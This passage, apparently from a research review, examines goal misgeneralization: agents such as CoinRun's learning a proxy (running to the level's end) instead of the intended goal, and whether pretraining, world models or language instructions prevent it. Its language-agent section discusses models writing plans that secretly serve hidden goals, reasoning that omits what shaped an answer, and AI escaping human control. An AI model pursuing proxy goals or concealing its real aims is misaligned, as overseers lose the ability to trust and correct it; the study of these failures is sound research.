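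The changed backgrounds probably don't account for all of RRL's shortfall. In Shah and Kumar's own tests on these simulated figures, an agent with RRL's features scored 148 for walking in unchanged scenes, while RAD, which learned its features from the task, scored 918. RRL's low score there is a capability failure and doesn't show whether the agent would follow a misleading cue.

The choice of stage could matter more for learning the right goal than for learning to walk. Early stages of an image network mostly represent edges and outlines, and later ones represent what kinds of objects are in the image. Features that already distinguish a coin from a wall are more likely to be in the later stages, which PIE-G discards. So the features that best help an agent ignore a new background may not be the ones that would help it seek the coin.

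### Why pretraining sometimes made no difference

Ortiz and colleagues found that pretrained features did not help on the main tests of their benchmark. Their agents learned by imitating recorded behaviour, with a million time steps for each task. In one condition, a video played in the background while the camera moved and the figure's colour varied. An agent trained from scratch on recordings of expert walking scored 913 in that condition, compared with 948 without distractions. An agent with a frozen DINO encoder, pretrained on unlabelled photographs, scored 33, below the average of 40 for recordings of random movements.

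DINO was the only encoder in the study pretrained on outside images. The others were pretrained on the benchmark's own recordings, and the best of those that used only images and actions scored 883. That encoder learned to infer which action the figure took between two successive frames, which the background doesn't help with.

The same distractions also reduced the reward of agents that learned from scratch, from 861 to 329 for the running cheetah and from 587 to 82 for a walking humanoid. With DINO, the rewards under distraction were even lower, at 120 and 9.

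The walker earned just 594 with DINO even in plain scenes, so distractions were not the only problem. The researchers trained decoders to recover information from each encoder's features. From DINO's features, the decoders could reconstruct the picture well, including the irrelevant parts, but not the walker's posture and speed. The features of the agent trained from scratch showed the opposite pattern. The input format may also have hurt DINO's results, because the researchers had to pad images of 64 by 64 pixels to the 224 by 224 that it requires.

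These results probably differ from PIE-G's mainly because of what the agents saw in training. Ortiz and colleagues trained their agents on recordings that already contained changing backgrounds, then tested them on new backgrounds of the same kind. Because the backgrounds varied independently of the task, training on the task taught the agents to ignore them. PIE-G's agents trained in one scene, so they had less opportunity to learn this from the task, and the pretrained network could make up for it.

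Another result from Ortiz and colleagues fits this explanation. When they cut the expert recordings to 1% (20 episodes), pretraining an encoder on plentiful recordings of less skilled behaviour did improve the policy, especially with distractions. So pretraining can make up for missing task data, but the features still have to contain the information the task needs.

Choosing the right pretrained network is also difficult. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 of them on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each network, trained small policies on 10 demonstrations per task, and then changed the lighting or textures or added up to nine unfamiliar objects. Networks designed for robot manipulation, mostly trained on video of people handling objects,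 had no advantage in the changed scenes. The best of these ranked seventh, and another's average success rate fell from about 40% to 7%.

The best predictor of success in changed scenes was how well a network separated objects from their surroundings. This result applies to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how much attention to give each one. Burns and colleagues compared the pixels A that a network's attention picked out with the pixels B that actually belonged to an object, using the Jaccard index:

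J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Transformers with a higher index generally kept more of their success when the scene changed. Among transformers, neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture predicted how much success they kept. Since all 15 networks were pretrained, the study ranks kinds of pretraining but can't show how much any of them improves on training from scratch.

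One test on a real robot came closer to moving the coin. The robot learned to pick up a screwdriver from 50 demonstrations, and the researchers then changed both the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light. With MoCo-v3, a general image network that separates objects well, the robot located the screwdriver reliably but often failed to grasp it, and succeeded in four of ten attempts. With MVP, a network designed for control, the robot could not locate the screwdriver and succeeded in none. The result suggests that good object features can help an agent follow a target to a new place. But ten attempts are few, and the failures with MVP look like errors of perception rather than pursuit of a different goal.

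### When the cue predicted the right answer

Language research offers a more direct test of confounded training. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Shared vocabulary is a typical misleading cue in this task. Sentences that use the same words often follow from each other, but "the dog chased the cat" does not imply "the cat chased the dog".

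Earlier work had found that pretrained models such as BERT relied less on such cues. Tu and colleagues attributed this to the models' ability to generalize from a small number of counterexamples in the task's training data. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. When they were extremely scarce, training on suitable additional tasks at the same time helped, again mainly by improving what the models learned from the few counterexamples.

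In the terms used for agents, the counterexamples are disambiguating examples. Pretraining helped the models learn from them but could not replace them.

The earlier calculation can produce the same pattern if the network represents some features more strongly than others. Let the network multiply the coin feature by s_g and the cue by s_c before the final layer combines them. A stronger feature needs less weight to have the same effect, so training picks it up faster. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and the cue always matches the coin, it ends at

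a = s_g² / (s_g² + s_c²) and b = s_c² / (s_g² + s_c²).

If the cue has strength 1 and pretraining raises the strength of the coin feature from 0.2 to 0.6, then a rises from 0.04 to 0.26. The cue is still stronger than the coin feature, so an agent that must choose between them will follow the cue with or without pretraining.

Now let a small share α of the examples show the coin without the cue. After an initial fast phase, the remaining error in the coin's weight, 1 − a, shrinks at a rate of about

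α s_g² s_c² / (s_g² + s_c²).

If α is 2%, the coin overtakes the cue after about 850 units of training time without pretraining and about 70 units with it. If α is zero, the coin never overtakes the cue, with or without pretraining. Pretraining could make the coin feature stronger than the cue, so that the agent favours the coin without any special examples, but it could also strengthen the cue.

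### Misleading cues that come from pretraining

Pretraining data contain misleading cues too. CLIP, which many systems use as an encoder, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images that place birds against land or water. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, its accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The birds were the same in each comparison, so the background must have affected the answer. A modified version of CLIP trained on only 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, which suggests that a larger dataset does not solve the problem by itself.

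Waterbirds is artificial, so other researchers built the CounterAnimals dataset to look for the same weakness in real photographs. It has a Common set of animals in their usual surroundings and a Counter set of animals in less usual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model from the original CounterAnimals study was more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the Counter set than on the Common set. This suggests that CLIP uses the surroundings to recognise the animal.

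If reliance on the background explains the gap, removing the background should close it. In the 2025 study, researchers did this with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. For some large models, the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another. The researchers concluded that reliance on the background could not fully explain the gap in these models.

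*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels one at a time and measured how CLIP's answer changed. It attributes CLIP's errors mostly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. It also introduces COVAR, a dataset that varies these factors systematically. Photographs in the two CounterAnimals sets differ in many ways at once, so a lower score on one set doesn't reveal the cause. The Waterbirds result is better evidence of reliance on the background because the birds stayed the same.

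Other recent work suggests that general pretraining gives CLIP some advantage, but also brings new kinds of error. *From What to How* (2025) measures how often a model scores a true example of a class above an image that contains something associated with the class but not the class itself. CLIP did better on this measure than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse than the linear classifiers on ambiguous words, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine), and on images that contained writing.

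Newer pretrained models that answer questions about images still rely on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns that occur in real images and found that even the strongest frequently made this error. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The study doesn't include models without pretraining, so it doesn't show whether pretraining reduced the problem.

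The same researchers trained models on synthetic examples in which some of the cues failed. The models improved on misleading patterns that the examples didn't cover. If examples about some cues can make a model rely less on other misleading cues, designers don't need to foresee every case missing from the training data. But the training also lowered the models' overall performance, possibly because the cues they stopped using were often right.

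### How further training can damage good features

Many designers don't freeze the pretrained network but continue to train it on the task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares three ways of adapting a network:

- Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new final layer.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the layers together.
- LP-FT starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes everything.

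Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on images like those in training, but it could do worse when the test images were very different. LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole model, did better on both kinds of image.

In a simple example of the mechanism, a pretrained layer computes the feature z = px₁ + qx₂, with p = q = 1, and a new final layer multiplies z by v, which starts at 0. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the pretrained feature is already perfect and only v has to change, to 1. But in every training image, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

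Linear probing changes only v, which reaches 1, and this also gives the right answer for images where x₂ is not zero. Full fine-tuning changes v and p together until vp = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps p² − v² constant, here at 1, so training stops at about p = 1.27 and v = 0.79. q stays at 1 because x₂ was zero in every training image. For a new image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network therefore gives 0.79 instead of 1. The answer is wrong because fine-tuning changed the feature for familiar images and fitted the final layer to that change, but left the feature for unfamiliar images as it was.

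LP-FT avoids this in the example. After linear probing, v is 1 and the training error is zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In real networks the error after linear probing is rarely zero, but it is smaller than with a random final layer, so the features should change less.

The same damage can occur in agents. When Yuan and colleagues trained PIE-G's encoder along with the policy, the reward on a walking task with a video background fell from 600 to 455. These tests changed only the appearance of the scene, but confounded training could plausibly cause more specific damage. If the coin always lies beside the wall, the agent loses no reward when its encoder merges the coin and wall features. An agent that could clearly distinguish the two at the start could then lose that ability before anyone moves the coin.

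### Frozen features and the choice between them

Freezing the encoder prevents that damage, but training on the task still determines how the agent uses the features. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) shows how much this can matter. Its researchers ranked the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they contained misleading cues associated with the class. They then compared accuracy on the images with the most of these cues, acc_top, and the fewest, acc_bot. More accurate models tend to do better on both, so the researchers calculated

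effective robustness = acc_bot − β(acc_top),

where β(acc_top) is the accuracy that the general trend across models would predict for the images with the fewest cues. A positive value means that a model does better without the cues than its accuracy with them would suggest.

When the researchers trained a linear layer on ImageNet using features from CLIP's frozen image encoder, effective robustness dropped significantly. The encoder's features had not changed, but the new layer had learned to combine them in a way that depended more on cues common in its training images.

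The same could happen to a CoinRun agent with a frozen encoder, because reward would still train the layers that turn features into actions. An encoder that separates objects well would probably provide one clear feature for the coin and another for the wall. If pretraining strengthened both features by the same factor, the coin's share in the formula for a would not change.

Pretrained vision can make the coin an easy feature for the agent to use, so that fewer levels with the coin in an unusual place are enough to teach the intended goal. In CoinRun, putting the coin in an unusual place in 2% of training levels helped a great deal even without pretraining, and with suitable features the necessary share might be much smaller. But if the coin is at the end of every training level, the agent has no reason to prefer it to the wall, even if it sees the coin clearly.

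## Does a better world model lead an agent to the right goal?

The CoinRun agent goes straight from an image to an action. A model-based agent first predicts where its possible actions would lead and then compares the results. PlaNet, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses as an example, does this with three parts:

- The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A state here is a compressed summary that another network infers from the observations.
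- The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts how much reward a state brings.
- The planner generates many action sequences, uses the transition model to predict the outcome of each, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its proposals toward the sequences that score best.

Later agents such as Dreamer replace this search with a policy trained on predicted trajectories, but they still keep prediction separate from scoring. Their goals therefore depend mainly on what the reward model has learned.

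### Better prediction with the wrong scorer

The planner can misjudge a plan for two reasons. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned reward model. Let s_t be the states that the plan would really produce and ŝ_t the states that the transition model predicts. The planner's estimate then differs from the plan's true reward by

Σ r̂(ŝ_t) − Σ r(s_t) = [Σ r̂(ŝ_t) − Σ r̂(s_t)] + [Σ r̂(s_t) − Σ r(s_t)].

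The first bracket is the error from bad prediction, and the second is the error from bad scoring. A better transition model shrinks only the first. The coin is at the end of every CoinRun training level, so if the reward model has learned to reward reaching the end, the second bracket is zero until someone moves the coin.

Suppose the coin now sits on a side platform, and five hazards lie between the agent and the end of the level. An agent whose predictions let it clear each hazard with probability 0.8 reaches the end in 33% of levels (0.8⁵) and dies in the rest. If better predictions raise that probability to 0.99, it reaches the end in 95% of levels. It collects no coins in either case. If its reward model valued the coin instead, and five hazards lay on the way to the platform, the same improvement would raise its success at the intended task from 33% to 95%.

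Ngo and colleagues argue more generally in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a better transition model would probably reduce failures of capability. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. In the example, most of the attempts that ended in early death become successful runs past the coin.

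In this argument, the reward model stays fixed while the transition model improves. In practice, both usually take the same state as input, so a world model that represents the state better may also change what the reward model learns.

### Giving the scorer something to attach to

Suppose the state has one entry c for touching the coin and another entry e for reaching the end, and the reward model computes w_c c + w_e e. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the confounded training levels, as with the coin feature and its matching cue earlier. A single level in which the agent reaches the end without the coin and earns nothing forces w_e to 0 and therefore w_c to 1.

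Now suppose the world model merges the two into one entry m, which is 1 at the end of the level with or without the coin. If a share α of the examples show the end without the coin, the reward model's average squared error is

(1 − α)(1 − w)² + αw²,

which is smallest at w = 1 − α. With 2% of such examples, the reward model still gives the end of the level a value of 0.98. It has the evidence that the end is worthless but no variable with which to express it, unless training also changes the state.

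This is the best argument that a good world model helps with goals. It can make a few disambiguating examples enough.

A world model may not learn from the training levels alone to represent the coin and the wall separately, because a model that represents them as one object predicts those levels perfectly well. It has to learn the distinction from other experience, such as general video or play in other levels. *CoinRun* describes an agent, ACE, that trained on the ordinary levels and then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there. ACE went for the coin, and turned back for it in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Levels without reward information can show that the coin and the end of the level are different targets, but not which one is right, so ACE's preference for the coin must come from something else in its design.

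A world model can also lose the distinction by compressing too much. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, train a world model to keep information that predicts reward and to drop most of the rest. Their method maximizes

E[Σ log q(r_t | z_t)], subject to E[Σ D_KL(p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) ‖ q(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t))] ≤ ε.

Here z_t is the state and x_{t+1} encodes the next image. The term D_KL measures how far the new image shifts the state from what the model predicted without it. A background television changes unpredictably, so recording its picture would use up the allowance ε without improving reward prediction.

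Zhu and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to cross a furnished room while two televisions played random videos. After 15,000 training steps, it reached its goal in 62.5% of attempts. Dreamer, which learns its state by reconstructing whole images, never reached it. The televisions were irrelevant to the task, but the same objective could do harm in confounded training, where the coin is always at the end of the level. Once the state records the end of the level, the coin adds nothing to the prediction of reward, so the objective favors discarding it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their world model keeps only information relevant to its task, and what is relevant depends on the training reward.

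### What capable agents must know

Agents may acquire a world model even if nobody builds one in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can achieve many different goals given to them as input. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The proof assumes that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change.

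Under these conditions, the agent's policy contains enough information to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

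The proof uses goals that the agent can satisfy by achieving either of two incompatible sub-goals. The agent's choice of action gives information about which sub-goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. The paper proves that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

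They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only partly, and to less general agents.

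The theorem concerns what an agent knows and takes the goal as given. The environment in the proof has no reward function. The CoinRun agent receives no goal as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent already pursues the goals it receives, because an agent that received "get the coin" and ran to the end instead would fail the competence condition. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective, and running to the end of the level is one such objective.

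They contrast their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. This method can fully determine the goal only if the researcher knows how the agent behaves in several environments. A perfect model of CoinRun would therefore not be enough to identify the agent's goal if the coin was always at the end of the level.

Moving the coin changes the environment, and Richens and colleagues argue that coping with such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. The agent may need to know which of two correlated variables causes the other. A transition model can be accurate about everything that happened in training without capturing which variable is the cause.

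### Pretrained features in model-based agents

Experiments on pretrained vision give some evidence about whether prediction and scoring improve together. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) tested frozen pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, in two model-based agents on ten tasks. Training included 80% of the variation in properties such as colour and size, and the test used the remaining 20%. Agents that learned their own visual features usually needed no more experience than agents with pretrained ones, and did better in the test.

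The researchers measured the errors of the transition and reward models separately on one task, swinging a pendulum upright. Agents with pretrained features predicted the next state about as accurately as agents that learned from scratch, but they were generally worse at predicting reward. Task performance correlated clearly with reward error (r = −0.66) but only weakly with next-state error (r = −0.22, which could easily be chance). The researchers suggest that because pretraining doesn't use reward, it may drop information the reward model needs.

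These results are consistent with the argument that predicting outcomes well doesn't guarantee scoring them well. They don't show that the reward models had learned a proxy, since an inaccurate reward model may just be noisy. Computing rewards with a pretrained model such as CLIP would replace the learned reward model's errors with the pretrained model's own.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because the agents had already seen the same kinds of variation in training. Jones and colleagues added tests that changed things that had stayed constant in training. They gave the model-based agent DreamerV3 either its usual visual network, trained from scratch, or a pretrained one, which they froze, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned.

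In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a green sphere. All the agents coped fairly well with unfamiliar objects in new positions, losing 4.7% of their reward on average, but those with pretrained vision did worse than the one trained from scratch, as in the earlier study. When the table's texture also changed, the agent trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random, while a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 agent lost only 28% of its reward.

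The pattern was similar in a driving simulator, where the agents trained in mostly clear, sunny conditions. In moderately bad weather, the agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its reward and an agent with frozen DINOv2 features lost 6%. In the worst weather and lighting, the losses were 87% and 33%. Each result comes from only three training runs per agent, but the differences are large.

The two studies are compatible because pretraining helps most with features that never varied during training on the task, which also reconciles the results on agents without world models. Neither study tests the choice between goals. Objects had appeared in many places during training, so the arm could not have succeeded by always reaching for the same spot.

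One failure does suggest reliance on a misleading cue. A fully fine-tuned CLIP agent paid more attention to the table than the other CLIP agents did, and it tended to turn its camera away after the texture changed. The researchers suspect it had learned to use details of the original texture to do the task. It did worse than a random agent after the change, so this looks like a capability failure caused by a bad cue rather than competent pursuit of another goal.

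### Robots that predict video

Robotics researchers now also use "world model" for systems that generate video or predict images and actions together, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. One such system is the world-action model, a robot policy that produces actions along with a prediction of what the cameras will see. It often starts from a video generator pretrained on large amounts of general video.

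A transition model predicts the result of an action that the planner proposes, whereas a video policy predicts what a robot will do in a scene after receiving an instruction, so the video policy's prediction already contains a choice of goal. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) uses a small decoder to turn the generated video into motor commands, and its results suggest that the video generator is in effect the policy.

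A video world model predicts p(v | o, ℓ), the probability of a future video v given the scene o and the instruction ℓ. If each training scene came with only one instruction, then p(v | o, ℓ) = p(v | o) throughout the training data, and a model that ignores the instruction can predict the training videos as well as one that uses it. Pretraining on varied video might counteract this by teaching the model that different instructions in the same scene lead to different futures.

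Some developers claim such a benefit. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that video pretraining lets robots perform new tasks without further examples, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that its model beat a larger video model by 11% at following instructions in open-ended tasks. But a model may generate the right video even when the robot takes the wrong action. *Action Images* (2026) calls this gap between generalization in video and generalization in action a central bottleneck.

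In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to moving the coin. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and chose scenes in which the robot had learned to pick up one object. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that was visible, within reach and present in the training data.

Both world-action models in the study almost always went for the old object. FastWAM, which uses video prediction only during training, went for the old object in 98.3% of trials and the newly named one in 0.5%. LingBot-VA, which also generates future images while it acts, went for the old object in 96.3% of trials and the newly named one in 1.8%. The study's two vision-language-action models mostly made the same mistake.

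A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because FastWAM finished the old task in 95% of the trials in which it was no longer supposed to. Predicting video was not enough to prevent this habit, but the study did not include a version of FastWAM without video pretraining, so it is unclear whether pretraining made the habit weaker or stronger.

The same models depended heavily on words in other tasks. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, FastWAM still completed 87% of the original tasks in the scenes with one familiar target object. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, which use one scene for several goals, the same change cut FastWAM's success from 97% to 4.8% and LingBot-VA's from 97.2% to 12%. This is probably because the robot could not tell what to do in those tasks from the scene alone, so training had to teach it to use the instruction.

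A policy that ignores its instructions can still pass tests that only reword them, because the right behaviour stays the same. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.4% of tasks with changed wording, but this result alone doesn't show that it used the instructions.

Rewording an instruction can still expose failures of understanding. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested three world-action models in 864 simulated trials. They described the same arrangement by the position of either object, for example by asking for the mustard to be to the right of the raisin box or for the box to be to the left of the mustard. Both versions told the robot to move the mustard. The robot succeeded in 20 of 24 trials with the first wording and 2 of 24 with the second. Across all tasks, the second kind of wording lowered success by 12.2 percentage points.

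Language grounding may be part of the problem. When the researchers tested one policy's language model separately, it misread six of ten instructions of the second kind, each time reversing a relation such as left and right. A robot with this fault may be pursuing the goal as it misunderstood it from the instruction.

The scoring in these trials was also imperfect. In one trial, the robot was supposed to put a cube behind a bowl but moved the bowl in front of the cube, and the automatic check counted this as a success. An agent trained with the same check as its reward would be rewarded for moving the wrong object.

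Broader comparisons don't settle whether video prediction helps. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) finds that video prediction makes policies more robust to visual changes, though some designs lost up to 2.9% when the wording changed. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds that world-action models fit familiar conditions better and vision-language-action models generalize better to unfamiliar ones, but enough varied pretraining data can make up for either weakness. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that world-action models often make more progress with the target object and disturb other objects less, but describes its evidence as associative, not causal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that predicting future features may make vision-language-action models less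 sensitive to changes in camera or lighting. Most of these results concern nuisance features or overall success.

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical agents with weaker and stronger world models on the same confounded task, then checked which goal they pursue and whether they could have achieved the intended one. The second check would be easier for an agent with a separate reward model, because researchers could replace the learned reward model with a correct one and leave the transition model and planner unchanged. If the agent then fetched a coin from the middle of the level, it had the necessary skill and the problem was in the learned reward model. If no reward model reading the same state could make it fetch the coin, the problem would be in the world model or the planner.

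## Does telling an agent its task in words keep it from learning a proxy?

The CoinRun agent received no description of its task, only a reward that fitted two goals, so telling it to get the coin might have helped. Researchers have used such descriptions as an input to the agent, as the basis of a reward that changes from moment to moment, and as the standard a language model uses to judge the agent's behaviour.

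### Why words might settle the goal

Starace argues for giving agents their tasks in natural language in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023). A designer has to express the intended task somehow, and the same expression may fit several tasks, either because the language is too limited or because the designer chose a vague expression. In a language without negation, for example, a designer could not tell an agent to avoid something. Starace treats reward as a language for expressing tasks too, and expects it to lose more of the designer's meaning than English does, because a reward is a single number and people find it more natural to say what they want in words.

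The argument uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If N is the task the designer has in mind, and p(n) is the probability that it is task n, then

H(N) = −Σ p(n) log₂ p(n).

Starace expects that

H(N_reward) < H(N_words) ≤ H(N),

where N_reward and N_words are the same task expressed as a reward and in words. This is a conjecture about how people specify tasks, and Starace does not prove it.

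Suppose the designer of a platform game could have any of four tasks in mind, all equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty: get the coin, reach the end of the level, kill every enemy, or stay alive as long as possible. If the agent earns 10 points for touching a coin that always lies at the end, the reward rules out killing every enemy and staying alive, but not reaching the end, so 1 bit remains. The sentence "get the coin" removes both bits.

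The reward was ambiguous here only because of the levels, so the advantage of words is that their meaning doesn't depend on which levels the designers built.

The same measure also shows a weakness in the argument. If every training run comes with the same sentence, that sentence has probability 1 and entropy −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. It informs people because they already know English, but an agent that starts from random weights can learn nothing from an input that never changes. Pretraining can supply the meaning, but confounded training still gives the agent no reason to act on it.

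Words can be ambiguous too. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies instructions that identify an object by its features, which can leave the learner unsure what the teacher meant. To reduce this ambiguity, the teacher chooses more helpful instructions and the learner infers the teacher's preferences. If the mouse that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze were told "Get the yellow line," it still would not know whether to choose a yellow gem or a red line.

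### Goals that people can read

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs built around a large language model. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs, observations and plans in files as ordinary sentences. It passes the relevant sentences to the language model, which writes a plan, and then acts on that plan. In one simulated town, a character whose goal was to run in a local election spent the day asking the other characters for their votes.

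If an agent's goal is a sentence, designers can read it and change it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to two of the standard failures. In Keys and Chests, a language agent whose written goal is to open chests would know that surplus keys are useless, and so would not collect them. In the maze with the yellow line, designers could tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters, even if the two had always appeared together.

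They think this effectively eliminates worries about goal misgeneralization. In an illustrative calculation that also counts other advantages of language agents, the chance that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results falls from about 10% to between 0.05% and 1.9%.

The argument is most convincing for an agent whose language model is not trained further after pretraining. Nobody has rewarded such an agent for running to the right, so it has not had the training that usually produces a proxy. But if developers then train the model by reward on a confounded task, the goal file will still contain "get the coin", and the model can earn full reward without using it. The agent may then no longer do what the file specifies. For example, Baines and colleagues' clerk went through the charter's criteria in writing and then picked the cheapest crew.

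Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a more advanced language model might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They add that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also suggest having a weaker model check each plan. The first reply fails whenever developers tell the model that it is acting as an agent, as they often do in instructions for using tools. The second doesn't cover a proxy such as a habit of running to the right, because the habit is already in the weights and doesn't have to be stored in memory.

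The other worry is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. Earlier research found that when a prompt nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward an answer, they justified that answer without mentioning the nudge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, and they argue that a language agent's prompts would not contain such nudges. But a prompt can mislead a model by accident.

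In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) asked Gopher, a DeepMind language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, which requires first asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a pointless question, such as what 6 was. All ten examples fitted both "ask for the values you need" and "ask something before you answer", and Gopher did the second.

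No weights changed in that experiment, so a model can pick up a proxy from its prompt alone. Gopher is an old model, and current ones would probably not make this particular mistake. The case still matters for language agents because their memory files accumulate records of past behaviour. If those records are confounded, they could act like the ten examples and compete with the written goal.

### The instruction as an input

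Starace's thesis includes a definition that suits agents with instructions. Let M_c measure success at task c. An agent told to do task c₁ misgeneralizes in a new setting if it does better at some other task c₂:

E[M_c₂ | told c₁] > E[M_c₁ | told c₁].

Most experiments can't show this, because they report only success at the task in the instruction.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, tested an instructed agent in the confounded games of Langosco and colleagues. The agent used InstructRL, an existing design in which a network pretrained on images and text encodes both the game's picture and the instruction. It learned by imitating 500 expert runs of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right and the instruction was always "The goal is to collect the coin." When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often failed to collect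 it. They conclude that it had probably learned to go to the end of the level.

This agent had an advantage over the original CoinRun agent because its network had already been trained on coins and the word "coin", but it was still unreliable. The main comparison doesn't include a version without text, so it can't show whether the instruction reduced the error.

A little algebra shows what a constant instruction can do to a policy. Suppose the policy turns the instruction into a list of numbers z of length 1, multiplies it by a learned matrix W and adds the result to its image features. Each step of gradient descent changes W by some vector times zᵀ. If z is the same in every run, the changes add up to

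ΔW = h zᵀ,

where h is the total shift that training gives to the features. A new instruction z′ then shifts the features by

(W + ΔW) z′ = W z′ + (z · z′) h.

The first term is the policy's response before training on the task, and the second is a share of what it learned with the old instruction. Most text encoders give "collect the blue gem" and "collect the coin" similar embeddings. If the similarity z · z′ is 0.9, the new instruction produces 90% of the old shift, including any push to the right. This is only a sketch, since real policies have many layers, but it suggests why an agent may respond to a new instruction as if it were the old one.

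A policy has to use its instruction if different instructions call for different actions in similar scenes. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) trained an agent under this condition in Minecraft, an open-ended building game. They started with VPT, a model that had learned to play from 70,000 hours of video, and fine-tuned it on recordings of play. For each stretch of a recording, they picked a moment up to 200 steps ahead, gave the policy a summary of what was happening then as its goal, and trained it to predict the actions that led there. Similar landscapes came before many different outcomes, so the goal helped the policy predict the actions.

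The summaries come from MineCLIP, a network trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts to match clips with text. A small additional model converts a written instruction into the kind of summary a matching video would have. The agent completed 12 of 13 simple tasks robustly. It could also follow instructions to dig and to collect dirt when the researchers trained the converter without any instructions containing "dig" or "dirt", which made up about 10% of its instruction data. The researchers attribute this to MineCLIP's pretraining, so pretraining on text and video can help an agent understand instructions outside its own instruction data.

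Even so, the policy often ignored its goal and carried on as it would have without one. The researchers reduced this with classifier-free guidance, a method borrowed from image generation. They had left out the goal in 10% of training cases, so the policy could also act without one. At each step they ran it both ways and combined the scores it gave to each action:

guided score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal.

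In terms of probabilities, this makes the chance of action a proportional to

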